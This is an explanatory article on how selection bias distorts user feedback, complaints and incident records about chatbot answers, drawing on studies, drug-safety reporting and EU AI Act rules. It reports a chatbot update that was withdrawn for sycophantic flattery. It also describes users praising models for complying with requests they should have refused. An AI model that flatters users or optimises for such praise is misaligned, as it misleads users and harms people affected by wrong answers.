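# Selection bias in user feedback on AI answers

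## What user feedback on AI answers is, and where it can go wrong

User feedback on AI answers is what people tell the developer of a chatbot or similar system about the answers it gave them. It may be a complaint, a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or a correction typed into the chat. Developers rely on it because they have little else to judge a system by once it is in public use. As Morandi and Viswanathan point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), live traffic lacks the right answers that come with a benchmark, the kind of standard test that developers run before release.

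Most users never give feedback. The users who do, and the answers they choose to comment on, are not random samples. Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases a developer observes differ systematically from the cases the developer wants to know about. Developers still act on this feedback, sometimes with bad results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its chatbot ChatGPT in April 2025 because test users liked it, then withdrew it days later because the update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

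### The forms of feedback

Few people press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an AI answer, even though it takes only one click. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, in about 2% of conversations. This fits Morandi and Viswanathan's remark that explicit feedback usually covers less than a few percent of interactions, although the study's users were software developers at work, not the general public.

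Users give feedback incidentally when they type corrections in the chat to get a better answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts the negative corrections into four kinds: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and supplies the fix, points out an error without a fix, or asks for clarification. Such feedback is also scarce. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which just under 39,000 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, a little less than 4%, contained any feedback, some of it as terse as "wrong". Much of the feedback reflects only what one user wants, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model review the corrections in their own data, and it classified only 47.9% as useful for everyone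 who might ask the same question.

Researchers do not agree on what to call this second form. Sharma and colleagues count both corrections and ratings as explicit feedback, and use "implicit" only for what a developer infers from behaviour such as clicks and skips. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use "implicit" for comments they collect from chat logs. They say they collect feedback this way because asking users directly can be disruptive.

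In a side-by-side vote, the user sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The vote ranks the answers but can't show that both are wrong. Complaints and incident reports are longer and rarer, and they are the only forms of feedback open to someone who wasn't in the conversation. A complaint usually goes to the developer's support desk. OpenAI, for instance, directs people who need help with its GPT-5.5 Instant model to a chat bubble on its help site. An incident report describes a harm or a near miss, and may go to a regulator or a public database instead.

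Paid reviewers' labels differ from all of these because the developer chooses which answers the reviewers read. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists material from "human trainers" among the company's training data, alongside material from users. However, a reviewer is not the person who asked the question and has to work out from the text what that person needed, often with the model's answer in view.

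### What developers do with it

In the simplest use of feedback, staff monitor ratings and complaints after a launch for signs that something has gone wrong. They also keep flagged conversations as test material. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for such errors, and warned that these were "not a representative slice of all production traffic". On these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

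Companies also use feedback to help decide what to release. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, an experiment that compares two versions on live traffic, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Results based on feedback also appear in announcements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. That is a real improvement on errors that users noticed and chose to flag, but it doesn't show how the model does on errors that nobody noticed.

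The third use is training, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, and has used thumbs data as one of them. The terms on which developers collect these data shape the sample before anyone clicks. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not train on its business customers' conversations by default. Clicking either thumb is one way to allow a conversation to be used for training, and Anthropic then stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It stores rated conversations from its consumer products for the same period. Owners of its Team and Enterprise plans can also switch the buttons off for everyone in the organisation, which removes the entire workplace from the ratings regardless of the quality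 of the answers it receives.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the feedback that users do give. Liu and colleagues found that training on comments in chat logs improved performance on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the signal is strong and that the usual evaluations hide it. They asked two models to revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without; for the smaller one the rates were 53% and 26%. Another model did the scoring, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled,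 and comments helped there too. A user's correction is therefore probably useful for repairing the answer it concerns, but it can still be a poor guide to how many other answers need repair.

### From a harm to a record of it

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how long he may keep a departing tenant's deposit. The chatbot gives a clear, polite answer that is wrong. He follows it and keeps her money for weeks longer than the law allows. Five things have to happen before the developer has an accurate record of what happened.

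First, the answer has to affect someone, and here it affects the tenant, who is outside the conversation and has no button to rate it. Second, someone has to notice that something is wrong, but only the landlord reads the answer, and he has every reason to rate it highly because it is fluent and agreeable. Third, someone has to connect the problem to the answer, and the tenant may know that her money is late without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Fourth, someone has to report the problem, and the few people who report problems differ from the many who don't. Finally, a reviewer has to judge the report correctly, and one who reads the chatbot's confident account of the law beside the complaint may adopt its mistake.

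Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users and found several reasons why people don't give feedback even on their own conversations. Some didn't check answers when they were short of time. Some knew an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. Many instead rephrased the question, started a new chat, switched to another product or fixed the work by hand. Several of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but all of these reasons could apply to ordinary users.

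The share of harms that end in an accurate record is a product, in which each factor applies only to the cases that survived the steps before it:

P(accurate record | harm) = P(noticed) × P(attributed | noticed) × P(reported | attributed) × P(judged correctly | reported)

If half of the harms of every kind got through each of the four steps, one in sixteen would reach the record, and a developer could correct for the loss by multiplying by sixteen. In practice, some kinds of harm are lost more often than others. Code that crashes immediately almost always gets through the first two steps, while a wrong legal deadline may get through neither, so the mix of harms in the record differs from the mix that occurred. Collecting more reports through the same channel doesn't correct this difference.

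### Missing ratings and invisible errors

Statisticians call ratings "missing not at random" when the chance that a user rates an answer depends on the answer's quality. Morandi and Viswanathan write Y for the quality of an answer (1 if good, 0 if bad) and R for whether the user rated it (1 if so, 0 if not). The plain average of the ratings estimates E[Y | R = 1], the average quality of the rated answers. The developer wants E[Y], the average over all answers, and the two generally differ when R depends on Y. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users respond more often, or P(R = 1 | Y = 0) > P(R = 1 | Y = 1), which makes a system look worse than it is. They cite one deployment where the quality estimate was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after their correction. Both numbers come from their own earlier filing, so they illustrate how large the gap might be but do not confirm that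 the correction is right.

Users often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, though that account assumes they can. A visible error is one the user notices while reading the answer, such as code that will not run, a reply to a different question, or a total that plainly does not add up. A plausible error is one the user cannot detect from the answer, so the answer reads as good. Language models are prone to plausible errors and now make few of the slips that would put a reader on guard. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* observes that large models fresh from their first stage of training rarely misspell words or leave brackets unmatched, but do state specific falsehoods.

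Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately produced errors of this kind by having a model change correct answers as little as possible, so that they became wrong but still read smoothly. In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. In another, the central bank's rise in interest rates is described as the cause of high inflation, when the inflation had in fact prompted the rise. A database administrator would quickly spot the first error, and an economist would spot the second. Whether readers notice an error therefore depends on what they know as well as on the text, and people tend to ask about things they do not already know.

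Feedback can overstate the quality of AI answers as well as understate it, because some errors are plausible. A user who receives a plausible error behaves just like one who receives a good answer, and gives a thumbs-up if he rates it at all. Users over-report visible errors, which lowers the estimate of quality, while plausible errors raise it, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone which effect is larger. Strictly, the upward effect comes from users' misjudgement and not from selection bias, since plausible errors would still count as successes if every user rated every answer.

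### Satisfaction, quality and harm

How well a system is doing can mean three different things. User satisfaction is whether the person who asked is pleased with the answer. Answer quality is whether the answer is correct and fit for its purpose. Harm is the damage to anyone affected, whether or not they took part in the conversation.

A user's satisfaction with an answer, its correctness and the harm it does can all vary separately. The landlord was satisfied with a bad answer, and a correct one might have annoyed him. A wrong answer does no harm if nobody acts on it, while a correct answer can do considerable harm if someone uses it maliciously. Thumbs measure only satisfaction, and only among users who click. Researchers can easily treat satisfaction as quality. Morandi and Viswanathan, for example, call Y the "true quality" of an answer but define it as whether a human would rate the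 answer satisfactory. Satisfaction and quality agree when errors are visible, but an answer with a plausible error scores 1 on this definition, so even a perfect estimate of "true quality" would count it as good.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe no real product, and they are round so that the reader can follow what each kind of bias does to them. A chatbot gives 100,000 answers:

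| Kind of answer | Number | What the user believes | How users rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80,000 | It is good | Thumbs-up on 1% |
| Visible error | 10,000 | It is faulty | Thumbs-down on 4% |
| Plausible error | 10,000 | It is good | Thumbs-up on 1% |

Of the 10,000 plausible errors, 1,000 harm someone who, like the landlord's tenant, never sees the conversation. The example includes no other harm and no ratings beyond those in the table.

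The response rate is the share of answers of a given kind that receive a rating or complaint. Here it is 4% for visible errors and 1% for everything else, assuming that annoyed users are more likely to click than contented ones. This four-to-one ratio is moderate compared with the simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, which vary the strength of the selection bias from 1:1 to 30:1. The developer knows that the chatbot gave 100,000 answers and can count the thumbs up and down, but wants to know how many answers were good, how many had visible errors and how many had plausible errors.

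## Why complaints miss many of the people harmed

The 1,000 harmful answers in the worked example will receive about ten thumbs-up and no thumbs-down. The developer will hear of the harm only if somebody complains, and most people who suffer harm of any kind don't complain.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, set out how a harm becomes a complaint. They thought legal scholars paid too much attention to courts and too little to the troubles that never reach one. A person first has to see that an experience has injured her (naming). She then has to decide that somebody else is at fault and that something could be done about it (blaming). Finally, she has to take the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and ask for a remedy (claiming). Their example is asbestosis, which became grounds for compensation only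 when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. A sick worker still had to hold his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and then ask for money.

Naming, blaming and claiming correspond to the first three factors in the formula for an accurate record: noticing a harm, attributing it and reporting it. Drawing on studies of consumer disputes and personal injury, Felstiner and colleagues argue that most cases drop out early because people do not notice the injury, blame nobody for it, or complain to friends instead of the party responsible. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that use the framework, describes people as moving back and forth between these stages. A tenant might blame only her landlord until a neighbour tells her about a similar case. The order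 is still a convenient way to keep track of who drops out and why.

### People who never see the conversation

Many answers affect someone other than the person who asked. A manager has a chatbot draft a reference letter that undersells the candidate, who doesn't get the job. A doctor checks a dose with a chatbot, and the patient takes that dose. A woman describes a quarrel with her sister to a chatbot and sends her sister the message it suggests. Experiments on sycophancy have found that chatbots tend to side with the user. The candidate, the patient and the sister who receives the message have no transcript to read and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

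People harmed by a chatbot's answer to someone else also have trouble with naming, or recognizing that they were harmed. A candidate knows she was turned down, but most applicants are turned down. A patient may take a new symptom for part of the illness. To recognize the harm, each would have to know what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, and the only evidence is in someone else's chat history.

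### People who do not notice, or blame someone else

Even trained observers fail to recognise some harms, and they do not report all the ones they recognise. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a suspected drug reaction. Of those 55, 43 (78%) said they would have reported one if they had become aware of it. Some may have had few patients at risk, but others probably saw reactions without recognising them. Of the 77 who had reported at least one reaction, only 39 (51%) said they always reported them.

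A chatbot user who receives a plausible error has less evidence of the mistake than a nurse at a bedside would. Slow harms are even harder to notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Researchers also can't easily measure unreported harms by asking people about them. Felstiner and colleagues point out that asking shipyard workers about their symptoms may change what the workers notice.

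People who do notice may blame themselves. According to the psychological research that Felstiner and colleagues draw on, people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to speak up if they do. People complain more readily when they can blame someone else, especially someone who seems to have acted on purpose. A chatbot user may blame himself because he wrote the question, left something out, or ignored a notice telling him to check important information. He also has little reason to think the chatbot harmed him on purpose.

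Others blame a person, often correctly. The tenant in the deposit case blames her landlord, who did keep her money. If she takes him to a tribunal and wins, the tribunal will record a deposit dispute, with no mention of the chatbot. A patient may similarly complain about a doctor. A harm can therefore lead to a formal complaint, and even compensation, without the developer learning about it.

### People who do not know where to complain, or are afraid to

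Someone who blames a chatbot for harm still needs to know where to complain. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of health professionals and found that 34% did not know how to report a drug reaction, although reporting systems depend on them. A tenant harmed by her landlord's use of a chatbot is in a worse position, because she may have no account with the developer and may not know which company's chatbot the landlord used.

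She may also expect nothing to come of complaining. Felstiner and colleagues count an injury as a grievance only if the injured person believes that something might be done about it. They cite a study of American lawyers who typically talked clients out of small consumer claims by telling them that the matter was not serious or not worth pursuing. People who have had that experience, or have heard about it from others, have little reason to write to a technology company.

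Language and lack of time also deter people from complaining. A complainant has to explain in writing what went wrong, in a language the recipient reads, and people who work long hours have less time to do this. Fear can deter people who depend on the person who used the chatbot, such as a tenant who needs her landlord's recommendation for her next flat. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how aviation deals with fear by having NASA, the US space agency, collect confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. Confidentiality helps pilots, who were in the cockpit and know what happened, but it doesn't help a job candidate who doesn't know there was anything to report.

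Felstiner and colleagues argue that reforms such as small claims courts and lower court fees help only people who have already turned an injury into a dispute, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Similarly, a shorter complaint form behind a more prominent button would bring in more complaints, but mostly from people who had already noticed the harm and blamed the chatbot. To hear from the others who were harmed, a developer would have to seek out a sample of the people affected.

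### How much older reporting systems miss

Researchers have measured under-reporting most thoroughly in medicine. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and worked out how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the figure ranged from 82% to 98% across the middle half of the studies.

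Serious drug reactions were not consistently more likely to be reported. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for the serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

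The variation in reporting rates is as much of a problem as the average. To estimate the total, a regulator would have to multiply the number of reports by about 17 at the median rate, 25 at the Canadian rate or 1.4 at the Australian rate, and can't tell from the reports alone which to use.

Two groups can complain equally often but suffer different amounts of harm if one group reports a smaller share of it. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 people in one group, 20% of whom complain, and 400 in another, 5% of whom complain. The developer receives 20 complaints from each group. If it sets priorities by counting complaints, it will treat the groups alike, although four times as many people were harmed in the second. If it then translates its complaint form and the second group's reporting rate rises to 10%, that group's complaints will double to 40, and the chatbot will seem to have become more dangerous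 even though it hasn't changed.

Chatbot harms may go unreported even more often than drug reactions. Drug safety systems rely heavily on doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who know that drugs have side effects and can examine the patient. No such professional reviews a chatbot's answer to a question about a deposit. However, the medical figures can't be used to work out how much AI harm goes unreported, because the studies behind them required an independent search for the harms, which developers rarely have.

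### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

Cities have the same difficulty with broken pavements and fallen trees. New York's 311 service receives over three million reports a year from residents. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few problems, or its residents may not report the ones it has. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) distinguishes the two cases without an independent search for problems, by using duplicate reports that other people file about an incident the city already knows about.

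Suppose two streets each have ten reported fallen trees. On the first street, each tree gets several more calls within days. People there evidently report fallen trees, so ten is probably close to the true number. On the second street, hardly any tree gets another call. This suggests that even a first call was far from certain, so other trees probably fell there without anyone reporting them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg turn this into an estimate as follows. They assume that people report an incident independently of one another and at a constant average rate, λ reports per day, for as long as it lasts. This is a Poisson process. The city never observes when the incident began, but the first report proves that it exists, so the count can start there. It stops when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum period. For each incident *i*, let *Mᵢ* be the number of reports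 after the first one and *dᵢ* the number of days in the window. The estimate is then

λ = (sum of all *Mᵢ*) / (sum of all *dᵢ*)

The count has to leave out the first report. The city only has data on reported incidents, so every incident in the data has a first report, and including it would make people look responsive even on streets where they rarely report incidents. The end of the window also matters, because a window that always closed just before the second report would contain no reports, whatever the true rate was.

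Suppose residents report 100 fallen trees and the city inspects each one ten days after the first report. It receives 50 further reports over those 1,000 tree-days, which it can use to estimate how often trees go unreported. The reporting rate λ is 50/1,000, or 0.05 per tree per day. If that rate is constant, including before the first report, a tree lies for an average of 1/0.05 = 20 days before anyone reports it, and the probability that it gets no report in *T* days is e^(−λT). For a tree that would lie for 30 days before a neighbour cleared it away, that probability is e^(−1.5), or about 22%.

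The real data covered 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between 2017 and 2020. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Comparing smaller areas, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found that people in downtown Manhattan reported incidents at three times the rate of people in Queens, after allowing for the type of incident. Reporting rates were higher in areas with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents. The model did not fit perfectly, and they had to add a term for incidents that attract no further reports, whose share they estimated at 66%. They also checked the method against storms, for which they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

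The method does not work for most chatbot conversations. It needs several people who can come across the same incident independently, and Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say it suits public problems such as potholes but not private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. A chatbot's answer is usually private. Only the landlord read the advice about the deposit, so there will be no second report of it, and the lack of one is not evidence of how willing people are to complain.

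Liu, Bhandaram and Garg's method might work for faults that many people share. They suggest software bugs as one application, and a chatbot that gave every landlord the same wrong deadline would resemble a bug. The developer could treat the wrong deadline as the incident and count complaints from the first one until it corrected the model. It would need to recognise when differently worded complaints concerned the same fault, and to exclude complaints prompted by news coverage, which are not independent. The developer would learn how often people report the fault, but not what share of the people harmed reported it, because it wouldn't know how many people the fault had reached. If no user can detect an error, nobody may ever report it. The method would therefore work best for visible errors in widely used features, which developers are already likely to hear about.

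### What AI incident databases record

Much of the public evidence on AI harms comes from incident databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of them, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 905 and 657 incidents in May 2024. Anyone may submit an incident to either one, but submission is voluntary, and most entries come from the press. The data fields listed in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) show that a report in the AI Incident Database consists of a published article and its details, and that the submitter identifies the harmed parties from the coverage. A harmed person therefore usually appears in the database only after a journalist has reported on the incident.

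The definition of an incident affects which harms count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body with its own incident monitor, requires actual harm. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes harms that stay private. Sidhu and colleagues also find no agreement on whether one fault that harms many people is one incident or many.

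*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of child-related incidents, gives the clearest picture of who reports harm. All 1,331 of its cases reached the databases through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none includes a child's own account. The sources are mostly in English. The study did not record which channel each case came through, so it can't show which children had an adult to speak for them. Both the study and the databases cover only reported incidents, so the study can't be used to calculate a reporting rate like those in Hazell and Shakir.

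Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to address this problem by estimating harm from other sources. They point out that a raw count of incidents combines how often people report harm, how widely they use the system and how often it causes harm when they use it. They test their approach on conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm, and count a reply as harmful if it encouraged either or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They use OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to estimate that American users had about 2.4 million conversations seeking such support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

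Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated harm rose by a factor of about 1.7. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated rate of bad replies fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous, when by this estimate the average conversation of this kind had become safer.

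The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Dividing 12 by 4 million also wouldn't give a reporting rate, because a bad reply is not the same as an injury, and the 12 entries include three safety tests and three broad summaries alongside six individual cases. The comparison does show that we can't infer a trend from a database unless the share of harms that people report stays the same.

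### Complaints and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets harmed people complain without going through the press or the developer. Under Article 85, in the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers people who never used the system, so both the tenant and her landlord could complain.

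She would still face several of the obstacles above. She has to allege an infringement of the Act, and a wrong answer about deposits may not be one. She also has to find the right authority. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an online complaints tool at the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The tool takes complaints about AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and about most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would seem to include the best-known chatbots. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that only five countries had formally notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more were awaiting final national decisions.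 The AI Office's tool also requires complainants to identify themselves. Only people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, can report anonymously, through a separate channel.

Article 73 instead requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

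The AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, kept the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, was not postponed, so it formally applies already, but it will probably have little effect until the classification rules apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules facing delay. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

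Even when Article 73 takes full effect, providers will be able to report only the harms they know about, and they rely on complaints, which are incomplete, to learn of harms outside their own monitoring. The public may not see the reports either. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that no authority has a mandate to combine or publish them. American state laws are narrower. California's applies to a handful of leading developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's will do the same from 2027, and neither would cover the deposit.

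### What complaints can establish

Complaints are still useful. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains that voluntary reports can reveal rare and unexpected drug reactions that trials miss. A trial has a limited number of patients, whereas a report can come from anyone who takes the drug and can describe something nobody thought to look for. Developers' tests of AI likewise cover only the failures somebody anticipated. Operators of AI services also rely on people to report faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

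A single well-documented complaint can prove that a harm occurs. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for collecting individual reports in one place because several similar ones can point to the cause. One tenant's complaint about a late deposit might be a misunderstanding. But if twenty tenants complain and their landlords all relied on the same wrong deadline, the developer knows what to test. It can ask the chatbot about the deadline a few hundred times and measure how often the answer is wrong, a rate it could not get from the complaints.

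The number of complaints also depends on whether people think anyone will listen. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how police had strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop, and how she had won damages. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories, which showed that her case was not isolated and that many women had kept quiet. But the calls did not show how many such searches the police had carried out, because the number of calls also depended on who was watching that night and who felt able to call.

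## Which answers get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are selective, like written complaints, even though clicking a thumb takes far less effort. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up can therefore differ greatly from the share of users who were satisfied.

### How often users click

Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, gave feedback unusually often. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they gave a thumbs-up to 4% of the larger model's messages and a thumbs-down to about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a little over 2% for each in later data covering 227,000 conversations. At the low end, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant. Google's Cider Chat falls in between.

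| System | Messages with a rating | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, early data | about 7% | not given |
| BlenderBot 3, later data | about 4.5% | 19% |
| Cider Chat | 0.6% | 2% |
| Chinese assistant | not given | 0.16% (dislikes only) |

People probably rated BlenderBot 3 so much because it was a research demonstration they had visited to try out. The feedback rate also depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. In the later BlenderBot data, 31% of users clicked a thumb at least once, but more than 95% of the chatbot's messages received no rating.

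All these figures come from the companies that ran the systems, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. The samples are also selective. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, used data only from people who had joined a programme to share their conversations. The Cider Chat study left out anyone who made ten or fewer requests in nine weeks, so it missed developers who tried the assistant and quickly gave up.

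### Why so few users click, and which ones do

Hong and colleagues point out that a click does almost nothing to help the user finish a task. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, collected 78 answers from people explaining why they had not given feedback. About 35% said they didn't know they could, 27% lacked the time or interest, and 9% were unsure how to do it.

If this kind of silence is unrelated to how good the answers are, it reduces the number of ratings without pushing them up or down. But a user who does know about the button still needs a reason to press it, and the most likely reasons are irritation and gratitude. A merely adequate answer provokes neither, so ratings come mainly from people with strong feelings. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also give everyone else no way to record a middling opinion.

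Irritation seems to be a stronger motive for feedback than satisfaction, at least in what people type. *Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to classify the tone of developers' messages to Cider Chat. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, and nearly all the rest were neutral or opening messages with no earlier answer to react to. The study suggests that negative messages are more common because developers often have to point out a fault to get a better answer, but gain nothing from giving praise.

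Total likes and dislikes don't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to click. Likes slightly outnumbered dislikes on BlenderBot 3, but satisfied users may have clicked more readily, or there may simply have been more of them. The clicks also didn't always match other people's judgments of the same messages. Crowdworkers who reviewed messages from the smaller BlenderBot model agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

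Many dissatisfied users just try again. In the same 40,000 sessions that contained 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, which they found with simple rules and then checked with a language model. People also repeat questions for other reasons, but even if only one repeat in ten expressed dissatisfaction, those repeats would outnumber the dislikes by about sixteen to one.

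### Feedback that users type

Developers can look for dissatisfaction in the text of conversations, which gives them far more material than thumbs do. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Neither group is typical of people who use a chatbot at home or at work.

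Liu and colleagues first labelled about 110 conversations by hand, marking every user message after the first as positive feedback, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. Feedback was common, especially late in a conversation. In WildChat it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS the counts were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but those conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had picked because it contained feedback. The definition of feedback is also broad. It includes rephrasing a request and asking for missing information, and somebody who keeps talking about the same task will nearly always do one or the other.

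Other researchers found much lower rates in the same source. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Conversations showing dissatisfaction outnumbered those showing satisfaction by two and a half to one. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), an earlier paper by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 conversations. The three studies defined and detected feedback differently, and a rate of typed feedback is hard to interpret without knowing the definition and method behind it.

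Automatic detection is also unreliable. To cover more conversations than they could read, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each message. When they compared its labels with their own hand labels on whole conversations, it had found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

Praise doesn't always mean that an answer was good, so even a perfect detector would give a developer a misleading signal. In both collections, the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read through them and found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused, sometimes to coax it into going further. Training a model to earn more of this praise would teach it to comply with such requests.

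Negative feedback is a better guide to faults, but it did not identify especially useful training material. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, trained smaller models on those answers, and tested the models on WildBench, a benchmark of long and complex requests from real users. One small model, Mistral-7B, scored 56 after training on new answers to randomly chosen WildChat requests. It scored 52 when the requests were limited to those where the user had objected to the original answer, and 32 when GPT-4o-mini also followed the user's objection in writing the new answer. The order was the same for another model and for the LMSYS data, although the first two scores were usually too close to tell apart.

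One possible explanation is that WildBench requests are already clear. A model trained on corrections may learn to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated when it should follow the instructions.

### Why users hold back the details

Users seldom give specific feedback, which would help most. In their interviews, Sharma and colleagues identified several barriers. Users have trouble checking answers and explaining what is wrong with them. When the chatbot strays from their goal, they may give up on steering it back. They also type too little for the chatbot to act on, such as "try again", because writing more seems a poor use of their time.

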